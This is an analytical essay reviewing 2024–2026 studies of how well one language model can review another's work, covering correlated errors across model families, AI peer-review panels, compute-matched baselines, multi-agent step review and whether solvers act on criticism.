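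Two of the five families in the study had only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and both were less accurate than average. Without them, the logistic probes gave a joint rate of 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs. With the mass-mean probes, mixed pairs still had an advantage of about a percentage point, but it was no longer significant among models of similar size. Joint rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

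These experiments used short claims, and the researchers turned off the models' written reasoning, so a reviewer that works through a proof might behave differently.

The study also describes a test that detects some shared errors without needing the right answers. Each model separately judges a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the data sets, typically 8–37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false, and the test could prove that at least 2–11% were. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

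### Panels of many reviewers

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger panel makes up for the overlap between any two reviewers. Eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The study compared their reviews with those of the original human reviewers.

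Individual models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did. But the panel of eight models was equivalent to only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and its pooled reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers'.

A standard formula shows how quickly correlation limits a panel. If n reviewers are equally accurate and each pair's scoring errors have correlation ρ, then:

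equivalent number of independent reviewers = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.25, eight reviewers are worth 2.9 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only four. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes. By the same formula, this would correspond to a correlation of about 0.44.

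After the AI reviewers read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Wei and colleagues also had nine models make the final decision on each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human ones. The researchers tried six remedies, such as using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

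The study treats human judgement as the standard, which makes the results harder to interpret. If all eight models correctly see merit in a paper that the human reviewers undervalued, the study counts them as sharing an error. Its main measure of missed weaknesses leaves out problems that only the models noticed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. So the 33–47% can't be used as a false accept rate.

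The evidence that models agree too much is stronger because it comes from more than one comparison. The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews for another machine-learning conference and also found that the AI reviewers agreed with each other too much.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

If agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right, disagreement may still be a useful sign that it is wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured this without asking the second model for a review. The second model reads the question and the answer, and the system records the probability it gave to each token of the answer. For probabilities p₁ to p_T, the score is:

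cross-model perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

A high score means the answer was unlikely according to the second model. For example, Llama-3-8B confidently gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigned that year a low probability.

Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. A second model read the solver's answer once to produce a score, with higher scores suggesting an error. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, a wrong answer had a 73% chance of scoring higher than a right one, compared with 59% using the solver's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. Having the second model solve the question and comparing the answers worked better, but took ten to a hundred times as much computation.

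The signal was less reliable on other tasks. For some pairs of models on trivia questions, the solver's own uncertainty predicted errors better. The method may also work poorly on long solutions because it averages over every token. If every token has a probability of 90%, lowering one to 2% raises the score from 1.1 to 2.9 in a four-token answer, but only from 1.11 to 1.15 in a 100-token answer. A single false step in a long proof could therefore go unnoticed, so the score seems more useful for deciding which short answers need a full review.

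### When a weaker but different reviewer is better

Reviewers differ greatly in skill. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) describes a test in which four models reviewed 200 published journal articles, each with one planted flaw. The best model found 60.5% of the flaws and the worst found 17.0%, a gap too large to make up for by using models from different families.

Replacing a reviewer with one from another model family can improve a gate even if the new reviewer accepts somewhat more wrong solutions. Suppose a gate requires two reviewers from the same family to accept, each has a false accept rate of 20%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. The gate will pass 9.8% of wrong solutions. If replacing one reviewer with a model from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26, the gate will pass fewer wrong solutions as long as the new reviewer's false accept rate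 is below about 26%. A reviewer like Llama-3.3-70B, which accepted 83.5% of the flawed solutions in Hard2Verify, would be far too weak.

A weaker reviewer is easier to justify when the alternative is having the solver review its own answers. For example, a model might accept 50% of other models' wrong answers but 70% of its own, which matches the lowest of Jin and colleagues' odds ratios. A different model that accepts 60% of wrong answers from any model would score worse in a general test, but it would be the better reviewer for this solver, provided it accepted as many right answers. Developers therefore need to test a reviewer on the errors of the solver it will work with.

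In Song's experiment, the weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not meet this standard. It found 20.0% of the planted errors per session, compared with 27.1% for a new session of Opus 4.6. Flash's findings overlapped less with those of Opus, but partly because it found so few errors. The published averages suggest that Opus 4.6 and Flash together would find about 35% of the errors, roughly the same as two sessions of Opus 4.6, though using Flash might save money because it is cheaper.

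Gorbett and Jana's results are more encouraging for reviewers that are no stronger than the solver. On MMLU, the usefulness of the second model's score barely correlated with how much more accurate that model was than the solver. But the study had only 15 model pairs on this benchmark, too few to rule out a moderate effect. In the main examples, the second model was also always more accurate than the solver. On open-ended trivia questions, a stronger second model did help.

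In Lu and colleagues' experiments, review helped most with mathematics, logic puzzles and Sudoku, and least with questions that depend on knowing facts. A weaker model may be able to check a completed Sudoku grid that it could not have filled in, because it only has to look for repeated numbers. Different training helps a reviewer check a fact only if that training included the fact.

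## Comparisons of systems with and without review of intermediate work

Each review uses model calls that could instead go toward more attempts or longer reasoning, both of which often raise accuracy by themselves. A reviewer can therefore catch many errors in a test and still be a poor use of a system's computation. A useful study would compare a system that has a reviewer with one that uses the same amount of computation without a reviewer, but few studies do so.

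### What counts as a fair baseline

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a rule for judging systems in which one model reads another's work, including any system with a reviewer. To show that the reading helps, the system must beat a baseline that uses at least as much computation. To show that it doesn't help, a baseline that uses no more computation must do at least as well as the system.

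It is easy to underestimate how much reading costs. Suppose K solvers debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest answers before writing a new one. Let r be the share of tokens in one ordinary solution that the model writes, as opposed to the prompt that it reads. The debate then uses as many tokens as this number of independent solutions:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

With five solvers, two rounds and r = 0.5, the total is 10 + 10 = 20, so the fair comparison for this debate is a vote among 20 solutions. Many papers instead compare debates with a single answer.

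The choice of baseline often changes the result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-model system beat a single answer and the study also included a repeated-sampling baseline. In 53 of them, the system had no advantage over repeated sampling. Across the audit, multi-model systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines with repeated sampling or a matched budget. Many of these systems were debates, so the audit does not directly test reviewers.

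### Choosing among three candidates at every step

In *MAS-ProVe*, Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers by adding them to six existing systems. In Debate, two solvers answer and then revise over three rounds. AFlow and ADAS search for a good workflow on practice questions and then use it for every problem. MaAS, DyLAN and MAS-Zero can change the workflow from one question to the next. GPT-5-mini was the solver in all six.

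Each system generated three candidate continuations either after every solver call or after every full round of work, and the reviewer picked one of the three to carry forward. The reviewer couldn't reject all three, so when they were all wrong, it passed on a wrong one.

The main reviewers were GPT-5-mini as a generative judge, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scores an output as a whole, and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model for mathematics. With the judge, the same model was therefore both solver and reviewer. The tests were AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with 30 problems each, and 103 information-finding questions from GAIA, most of which need tools such as web search. The researchers ran each combination three times. These are the results on AIME 2024 with the judge, with the standard deviation between runs:

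| System | No added review | Review after each call | Review after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 74.1% ± 3.4 | 81.1% ± 1.9 | 72.7% ± 6.0 |
| AFlow | 65.7% ± 5.1 | 76.4% ± 6.4 | 69.4% ± 8.7 |
| ADAS | 62.5% ± 4.2 | 73.3% ± 12.8 | 70.8% ± 15.0 |
| MaAS | 76.4% ± 6.4 | 80.6% ± 8.7 | 77.2% ± 10.5 |
| DyLAN | 81.1% ± 5.1 | 85.6% ± 1.9 | 84.4% ± 1.9 |
| MAS-Zero | 37.8% ± 1.9 | 47.8% ± 1.9 | 50.0% ± 3.3 |

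Debate's rise from 74.1% to 81.1% is about two more problems solved. AFlow, ADAS and MaAS used a fifth of the problems for tuning, which left 24 for the test, so each problem changes the score by more than four points. The spreads also understate the uncertainty, because they measure only how much results vary between runs on the same problems, not how much they would vary on new ones.

Averaging over the six systems removes some of the noise:

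| Reviewer | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 55.9% | 18.8% |
| Judge, after each call | 74.1% | 58.8% | 22.5% |
| Judge, after each round | 70.8% | 57.0% | 23.1% |
| Reward model, after each call | 70.2% | 54.5% | 21.5% |
| Process reward model, after each call | 67.5% | 51.7% | 18.6% |

Across 36 combinations of system, test and decision point, the judge raised the score in 29, the reward model in 22 and the process reward model in 16. The score was highest with the judge in 24 combinations, one of them by 0.01 points, and with the reward model in the other 12.

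Venkataramani and colleagues attribute the judge's lead to how scoring models are trained. These models usually learn from the work of one solver, often in mathematics, which looks very different from the record of a multi-model system. That explanation is plausible, but the judge was also probably the most capable of the three models. In the AgentV-RL experiments, where all the reviewers were small models, the best process reward model beat most of the ordinary judges.

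The researchers also replaced the GPT-5-mini judge with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. The average score fell by one to three points, which was between a quarter and three-fifths of GPT-5-mini's gain over the system with no reviewer, depending on the test. The researchers take the small drop in points as a sign that judging needs less ability than solving, but the share of the gain lost is a better measure, because a judge that picked at random would do as well as the system with no reviewer. FARE-20B, an open model trained as an evaluator, did slightly better than GPT-5-mini on both mathematics sets and about the same on GAIA.

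It is unclear when a system should call the reviewer. The paper says that Debate benefits more from review after each round than after each call, especially with a judge. But with the judge, its figures show the opposite on both mathematics sets, where Debate scored lower with review after each round than with no review. With the reward model, review after each round worked better than review after each call on both sets, and it raised Debate's AIME 2024 score from 74.1% to 81.1%.

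#### What the reviewer reads

The researchers compared four ways of showing the judge what had happened so far: the latest step alone, the full history, a summary of the history plus the latest step, and a summary of everything. The judge did about as well with only the latest step as with the full history.

They conclude that summaries work best for systems with long histories. MaAS is the clearest example, with a history of about 8,800 tokens per question. Summarising the full history raised its AIME 2024 score from 80.6% to 84.7%, perhaps because the judge had less irrelevant text to read. DyLAN's results are mixed. The same kind of summary raised its AIME 2025 score from 70.0% to 80.0%, but so did showing only the latest step, and the summary lowered its score on AIME 2024. The gain may therefore come more from removing old text than from summarising it.

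On GAIA, summaries did worse than the full history for five of the six systems. The researchers think the summaries dropped details the judge needed to check a search.

#### Steadier results, but few rescues

Review mostly helped with problems that a system could already solve some of the time. With the best settings, systems solved more problems in all three runs. But when a system had failed a problem in all three runs without review, it rarely solved that problem in all three runs with review. In their conference slides, Venkataramani and colleagues conclude that review improves stability more than capability.

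This is what one would expect from a choice among three candidates. If each candidate has an independent 60% chance of being right, at least one is right 94% of the time, and a good judge can pick it. If the chance is 2%, that figure falls to 6%, and the rest of the time even a perfect judge has no right answer to pick. Some of the rescues probably had nothing to do with review. A system that solves a problem 30% of the time will fail three runs in a row about a third of the time, and may well succeed on the next.

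One of the published reviews shows how much work a judge may do to rank unfinished solutions. The problem was to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², the set needs a divisor that contains 3⁴ and one that contains 5². One candidate multiplied the counts for the two conditions as if no divisor could meet both, but 2025 does. The other two correctly counted the sets that meet each condition and stopped there. The judge ranked the false multiplication last, but only after solving the whole problem and reaching the correct final answer, 237, which is the sum of the numerator and denominator of the probability, 109/128. The system then carried forward an unfinished candidate and did not use the judge's answer.

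#### The extra computation

Generating three candidates at each decision takes about three times as many solver calls as the baseline, plus the reviews. Under the rule in *PACE*, these gains can't show that review is better than making more attempts.

A closer comparison in the study is with pass-at-3, the share of problems that at least one of three unreviewed runs solves. Pass-at-3 needs roughly as many solver calls as the reviewed system and assumes that the right answer is always chosen if any run finds it. A reviewer that only chose among those three finished answers could therefore never beat it. With their best settings, the reviewed versions of AFlow on AIME 2024 and DyLAN on AIME 2025 did beat it, which suggests that choosing between intermediate results can lead to solutions that three separate runs miss.

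However, the "best settings" were whichever of up to six combinations of judge and history scored highest on the test problems themselves. If six settings were equally good and their runs varied by five points, the highest three-run average would typically be nearly four points too high by chance. The study also does not include a comparison with the most practical alternative, a majority vote among three unreviewed runs.

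### Using step scores to guide a search

A system can also use reviews to manage a pool of solutions. Suppose the reviewer marks each step +1 if it is right and useful, 0 if it is right but adds nothing, and −1 if it is wrong. A solution's score is the share of its steps marked +1, with half credit for each 0. The system copies high-scoring solutions, drops low-scoring ones, and has the solver revise the rest using the marks. It keeps a revision if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

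The museum problem shows a weakness in this kind of score. Solver A has one sound line and two unsound ones, so it scores 0.33. B and C each have one sound line and one unsound line, so they score 0.5. The system would be more likely to drop A, even though correcting one subtraction would be enough to give A a sound answer. A better score would count A's second unsound line less heavily, because it follows from the first.

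Such a search also takes a lot of compute. Generating ten solutions, revising each one five times and reviewing every version once takes 60 solver calls and 60 reviewer calls. If a review uses as much compute as a solution, the fair baseline is a vote among 120 solutions rather than the original ten.

### Withholding answers that fail review

A reviewer may be more useful for deciding which answers to trust than for improving them. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes prover-verifier deliberation, a method in which the solver gives an answer and supports it with three to five claims that a reviewer can check separately. The reviewer accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. If the reviewer challenges a claim, the solver must defend it or change its answer. The system reports only answers that the reviewer accepted and the solver never changed.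 It can withhold the others or pass them to a person or a stronger model.

These are the results on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the solver:

| Method | Calls per question | Answers reported | Reported answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 plays both roles in one call | 1 | 63% | 83.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 reviews | About 3 | 77% | 84.2% |
| Haiku 4.5 reviews and must challenge at least once | About 6 | 65% | 89.9% |
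| Eight separate solutions all agree | 8 | 72% | 91.5% |

With the compulsory challenge, the system reported 129 answers, of which 13 were wrong. If it had answered every question, about 40 answers would have been wrong. But it also withheld 69 answers, of which 42 were right.

Sedoc and colleagues state that the method is not meant to raise overall accuracy. Even as a filter, it did not clearly outperform repeated attempts. Requiring eight solutions to agree led to more reported answers than the compulsory challenge, and more of them were right, but it used about two extra calls. The calls differ in length, so it is unclear which method used more computation.

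The stronger argument for review is that it catches errors that agreement among solutions misses. All eight solutions agreed on a wrong answer 12 times, and the review withheld 8 of those answers. When the system reported only answers that passed both the agreement test and the review, 96.3% of the reported answers were correct, but it reported only 54% of all answers. Using both tests takes about 14 model calls per question, and the researchers did not test whether agreement among 14 solutions would work as well.

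How well the filter works also depends on the subject. With GPT-5.5 as solver and Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewer on Humanity's Last Exam, 76.7% of reported mathematics answers were correct, compared with 27.6% of withheld ones. In engineering, 31.2% of reported answers were correct, compared with 55.6% of withheld ones, though there were only 25 questions.

### Do central checks stop errors from spreading?

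Developers might expect review to matter most in long tasks, where one bad result can spoil everything after it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, system design and task in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The tasks included web research, financial analysis, office work and software repair. In the main experiments, each system used one model, running either as a single solver or as several.

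The *independent* design joins the solvers' outputs without voting or cross-checking. In the *centralised* design, a coordinator divides the work and checks the results before combining them. The *decentralised* design is a debate. The *hybrid* design is the centralised one with some direct exchange between solvers.

The paper reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in the independent design and 4.4-fold in the centralised one. These figures don't mean 17 or 4 times as many failed tasks. A solver working alone failed 53.4% of tasks, so no system could fail even twice as many. They are estimates, from the records of each run, of the extra work that poor coordination caused. The success rates show much smaller differences:

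| Design | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one solver |
|---|---|---|
| One solver | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Central checks seem to have undone the damage from splitting the work among solvers, but did not make the system better than one solver. The independent design is also a very weak baseline because it doesn't even take a vote among the solvers. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of all the results, the error-growth figure had no significant effect of its own on success.

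The coordinator caught errors, reducing contradictions to 9.1% (from 12.3–18.7% without it) and omissions of earlier information to 8.3% (from 15.8–25.2%). Overall success didn't improve, possibly because coordination used effort the solvers needed for the task.

According to the paper, all the designs had the same total budget of reasoning tokens, but the centralised design had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as one solver. Because their success rates were nearly equal, this implies that the centralised design used about three times as many tokens. If so, one solver did as well with less computation, which is good evidence that the centralised design had no overall advantage.

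The average covers tasks with very different results. On financial analysis, the centralised design completed 63.1% of tasks and one solver completed 34.9%. But the independent design reached about 55% with no checking, so most of that gain came from dividing the research among several solvers. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each action depends on the one before, the centralised design scored 28.2%, compared with 56.8% for one solver.

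Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, controlled computation more tightly by giving one solver and five multi-model designs the same number of tokens for intermediate reasoning on questions that combine several facts. The multi-model designs included a debate, a team with a sceptic, and a group of solvers with a judge who picked the best answer. The single solver was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for the debate, 36.5% for the team with the sceptic and 31.0% for the judged group.

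Such a small budget puts any design that divides it among several workers at a disadvantage, although the single solver also performed competitively at larger budgets. Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, which implies that a message between models can't contain more information about the answer than the full record it came from. Their explanation assumes that a solver makes perfect use of the full record. A reviewer could still help by noticing something the solver overlooked, and Tran and Kiela expect multi-model designs to become competitive when a single solver struggles with a long or noisy context.

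### Where review is worth its cost

For questions with short answers, a vote among repeated attempts is the first method to try because it is simple and often matches more elaborate systems. Review is then worth adding only if it catches errors on which the attempts agree, as it did on GPQA Diamond.

The case for review is stronger when answers can't easily be put to a vote. Two correct proofs or reports will rarely match word for word, so something has to read them and choose. Even then, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a demanding baseline, in which the system generates several complete solutions, then a single call reads them all and writes or picks the answer. A system that reviews every step should have to beat this baseline with the same number of tokens. None of the comparisons here shows a system doing so.

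Review also helps more when a check takes much less computation than another attempt or is more reliable. Prewritten tests nearly doubled VERIMAP's score on olympiad problems, though a better solver did about as well on its own.

The judge raised MAS-Zero's AIME 2024 score from 37.8% to as much as 50.0%, but GPT-5-mini averaged 58.3% when it answered once by itself, so dropping the multi-model workflow would have helped more than reviewing it. In the centralised systems that Kim and colleagues tested on web research, using the stronger model for the solvers worked better than using it for the coordinator.

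Accuracy sets limits at both ends. If the solver almost never produces a right answer, there is little for a reviewer to find, and the money is better spent on a stronger solver. If the solver is nearly always right, revision can spoil more answers than it fixes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the point at which a round of revision stops helping:

break-even accuracy = recovery rate / (recovery rate + harm rate)

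At the rates in Zhang's example of self-revision, the break-even accuracy is 92%. Revision raises accuracy below that level, but using the same compute for more attempts might raise it further.

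## Whether systems act on correct criticism and resist misleading criticism

Some systems act on a review automatically, as in the MAS-ProVe experiments, where the system always carried forward the reviewer's choice. But when a reviewer sends comments to a solver, the solver can ignore them. Suppose a reviewer correctly tells Solver A that a discounted ticket costs £12, and A acknowledges the comment but answers £8 again. The reviewer would get full marks on a test of error detection, but the system would still give the wrong answer.

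A solver can also accept criticism too readily. If it always follows the reviewer's objections, an objection to a correct price will make a correct solution wrong.

### A pipeline and a discussion compared

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, measured uptake on 4,181 competition problems from Omni-MATH, a benchmark with ten levels of difficulty. One model, gpt-oss-120b, played every role. It also served as the evaluator, which compared submitted answers with the reference answers. They tested four systems:

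- **Single answer:** one solver answers once.
- **Retrying solver:** one solver submits up to three answers. After each wrong one, the evaluator reports the failure and gives a hint that does not reveal the answer.
- **Pipeline:** a planner breaks the problem down, a solver writes a candidate answer, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back with comments. The pipeline gets three attempts, with up to two rounds of review in each.
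- **Discussion:** three peers discuss the problem, and at each turn the system picks one to speak based on how confident they say they are. Once there is a candidate answer, each peer can approve, reject or revise it, and the group submits only if all three approve. It also gets three attempts.

| System | Right on first submission | Right in the end | Tokens per problem | Evaluator calls per problem |
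|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 | 1.00 |
| Retrying solver | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 | 1.69 |
| Pipeline | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 | 2.19 |
| Discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 | 1.35 |

The first column is the better guide to ordinary use, where no evaluator knows the right answer. Even in that column, the pipeline may have had some help. At one call per attempt, it would have made about 1.46 calls per problem, so some attempts seem to have included more than one call.

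Collaboration gave almost no benefit on the two easiest levels. On levels six to nine, the pipeline's final accuracy was about 10 to 16 points higher than the retrying solver's, and the discussion's was 14 to 20 points higher.

The discussion used about 5.5 million more tokens than the retrying solver for each extra problem it solved. Its token budget was enough to generate 33 single answers per problem. The study didn't include a vote among that many answers, so it can't show that either form of collaboration is better than repeated attempts.

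The best choice also depends on the price of an evaluator call, which could be a laboratory test in some uses. Yang and colleagues calculate:

cost per solved problem = (tokens + price of a call × number of calls) / share of problems solved

By this measure, the discussion uses fewer resources than the pipeline if each call counts as more than about 208,000 tokens, and fewer than the retrying solver if each call counts as more than about 988,000.

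### Detection, uptake and repair

The researchers wanted to see why the discussion did better than the pipeline. For each criticism, they checked whether the flagged answer was wrong, whether the system then changed it, and whether the new answer was right.

| Measure | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers that were wrong (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers that a reviewer flagged | 75.4% | 87.2% |
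| Flagged wrong answers that the system changed (uptake) | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Changes to these answers that made them right | 15.1% | 30.6% |
| Flagged wrong answers that became right (repair) | 5.1% | 28.6% |

The pipeline's reviewer passed 25% of wrong answers, compared with 13% in the discussion. The published counts imply that it also rejected fewer right answers, about 22% compared with 51% in the discussion. An objection in the pipeline was therefore stronger evidence of an error, but the solver usually left its answer unchanged.

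The repair rate is the product of the two rates above it, which is 0.336 × 0.151 = 0.051 for the pipeline and 0.935 × 0.306 = 0.286 for the discussion. If the pipeline had changed flagged answers as often as the discussion did, with the same share of its changes being right, it would have repaired about 14% of them. The pipeline's low uptake therefore explains much of the difference in repair, but the discussion's changes were also about twice as likely to be right.

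Here, any change to a wrong answer counts as "uptake", whatever the reason for the change. A criticism counts as useful if the answer was wrong, even if the reviewer misidentified the fault.

In one published example, the task is to find the largest starting value that keeps a sequence bounded, and the correct answer is 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰. The pipeline's solver answered 1. The reviewer correctly objected that some larger values also work, and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), but the pipeline still submitted 1. Yang and colleagues present this as a correct criticism that the system failed to use. However, the reviewer's proposed answer was also wrong, because squaring 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰ gives slightly more than 1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹. Adopting it would have counted as uptake without solving the problem.

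In an example from the discussion, the group considered a process that starts with the numbers from 1 to 1,024 and repeatedly replaces two numbers with their difference. The group had to find every number that could remain at the end. The first candidate answer included 1,024, which is impossible because no two of the starting numbers differ by more than 1,023. One peer proposed stopping the list at 1,022. The system made this the group's new candidate answer, and the other peers approved it.

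The discussion's high uptake comes partly from this rule, because a peer's correction can replace the shared answer directly, while the pipeline's reviewer relies on the solver to make the change.

Uptake may also explain less of the difference in final accuracy than of the difference in repair. From the first candidate to the end of an attempt, revision raised the share of right answers by similar amounts, 5.8 points in the pipeline and 6.7 points in the discussion. Much of the discussion's lead may therefore come from better first candidates. All three peers can suggest an answer before the group chooses one to review, while the pipeline has a single solver.

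### Attempts to increase uptake

Yang and colleagues tried two ways of making the pipeline's solver attend more to the reviewer. In the first, they required the solver to begin its reply by acknowledging the criticism. In the second, they put the criticism in the solver's working text, next to the current answer, instead of in a separate field for advice.

| Version of the pipeline | Right on first submission | Right in the end | Wrong first candidates left unchanged |
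|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.8% | 85.2% | 48.8% |
| Compulsory acknowledgement | 71.0% | 82.5% | 79.2% |
| Criticism in the working text | 74.5% | 86.3% | 69.8% |

Requiring the solver to acknowledge criticism reduced uptake from 33.6% to either 17.5% or 20.0%, as different parts of the paper give different figures. The researchers suggest that the solver could satisfy the instruction by writing the required sentence without revising its answer.

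The version that put the criticism in the working text was the most accurate of the three, and it used about 5% more tokens than the original. Its uptake, at 22.7% or 24.7%, was lower than the original's, so the gain in accuracy probably didn't come from greater uptake. The researchers suggest that the change helped the solver avoid some errors before the point at which they measured uptake. They describe this version as a partial remedy, mainly because it had higher uptake than the version with compulsory acknowledgement.

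Giving the original pipeline more rounds of review raised its final accuracy by the same amount, to 86.3%, but used 39% more tokens.

Repeating the main comparison with Gemma 3 27B on 835 of the problems gave stronger evidence against using uptake to measure overall quality. The discussion had higher uptake than the pipeline (74.2% versus 9.2%) and repaired a larger share of flagged wrong answers (17.4% versus 0.9%), but its final answers were right on fewer problems (58.7% versus 65.6%). The discussion's first submissions scored 38.3%, below the 42.6% for a single answer.

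Yang and colleagues accordingly treat uptake as something to measure separately, and don't claim that raising it always improves a system.

### When ignoring the reviewer helps

With gpt-oss-120b, the pipeline's tendency to keep its answers also protected the correct ones. When the reviewer objected to a correct answer, the pipeline kept it 92% of the time, compared with 71% for the discussion.

The published figures imply that 1,000 reviews in the pipeline repaired about 25 answers and spoiled 6, while 1,000 in the discussion repaired about 129 and spoiled 73. The discussion's reviews were more useful on this set of answers, over half of which were wrong. If reviews kept repairing wrong answers and spoiling correct ones at the same rates, they would spoil more than they repaired once the solvers' accuracy passed about 62% in the discussion and 69% in the pipeline. These rates would probably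 change, though, because easier problems are easier to review.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that tracked what happened after each rejection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 competition problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Three models then each reviewed all 100 solutions: Flash-Lite itself, gpt-oss-20b and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Flash-Lite could revise each rejected solution once.

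| Reviewer | Solutions rejected | Repaired | Spoiled | Answer unchanged | Changed to another wrong answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 59 | 9 | 3 | 24 | 23 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 52% |

Flash-Lite caught 85% of its own wrong answers, compared with 56% for gpt-oss-20b, but it also rejected 18 of its 52 right answers. This did little damage only because Flash-Lite ignored 15 of those 18 rejections when revising. It changed the other three answers, all to wrong ones. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, final accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% it had without review.

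By contrast, Jin and colleagues found that models were lenient when reviewing their own answers about medical images. A reviewer can therefore be too strict or too lenient with its own work, depending on the model and the task.

When Flash-Lite changed an answer, the new answer was right more often after a review by gpt-oss-20b (12 of 24 changes) than after its own review (9 of 35). This difference could be due to chance, as could the difference in final accuracy between the two reviewers. The evidence is clearer that gpt-oss-20b chose better targets for criticism, with only one false rejection. The experiment can't separate the effect of a different model family from that of greater skill, because it had only one competent reviewer from another family.

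Tanveer also had to shorten the reviewers' input to the last 2,000 characters of each solution. Even then, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances. With that reviewer, the system used about five times as many tokens as a single answer, but Tanveer did not compare it with a vote among five answers.

Even when the solver responds to criticism, its repairs often fail. *Detection Without Correction*, an earlier study that Tanveer cites, found that 53–94% of revisions were wrong after a model had flagged an error, across four model families and four benchmarks.

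### Errors planted in one participant

The studies described so far examine errors that models make on their own. Other researchers plant errors in one participant's work, which lets them compare the same system with and without those errors.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of six systems. All participants in a system used the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. The researchers either changed one participant's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages.

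Performance dropped by an average of 23.7% when participants passed work along in a line, 10.5% when they all talked to one another, and 5.5% when one participant oversaw others who could discuss the work. The average drop was largest for code, at 22.6%, compared with 9.9% for arithmetic and less for translation and judging texts.

An overseer may help less than these averages suggest. Both systems with an overseer were tested on all four tasks, but in each of the other groups, one of the two systems was tested only on code, the most fragile task.

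For the two more vulnerable arrangements, the researchers tried two kinds of protection. They told the existing participants to challenge one another's work, or added an inspector that intercepted every message and corrected any errors it found. These are the results for a three-person coding team, which solved 76.2% of tasks when nobody was faulty:

| Protection | Faulty instructions | Errors inserted in messages |
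|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Participants challenge one another | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Inspector | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Both | 75.0% | 73.8% |

With faulty instructions, the inspector alone recovered about 95% of the lost performance, and both protections together recovered 96.4%. With inserted errors, the inspector alone recovered about 76%, and both together recovered 93%.

The inspector replaces the original message with a corrected one, so it doesn't rely on other models to act on its criticism. This would also make its own mistakes harder to stop, although it did no measurable harm to this team when no fault was planted.

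These results are encouraging but dated. GPT-3.5 created the planted errors, which may have been easier to find than a current model's mistakes. The systems also relied too heavily on comments in the work about the work itself, such as a note claiming that someone had already fixed it.

A planted error sometimes improved the result. When one participant noticed it and asked for a correction, the solver occasionally fixed an older, unplanted error too.

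Faults in planning did more damage than faults in execution. In the two systems where the researchers compared them, accuracy on code was four to five points lower with a faulty participant assigning the work than with a faulty one carrying it out. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) similarly found that most failures its pipelines could not recover from began with a flawed plan in the first step.

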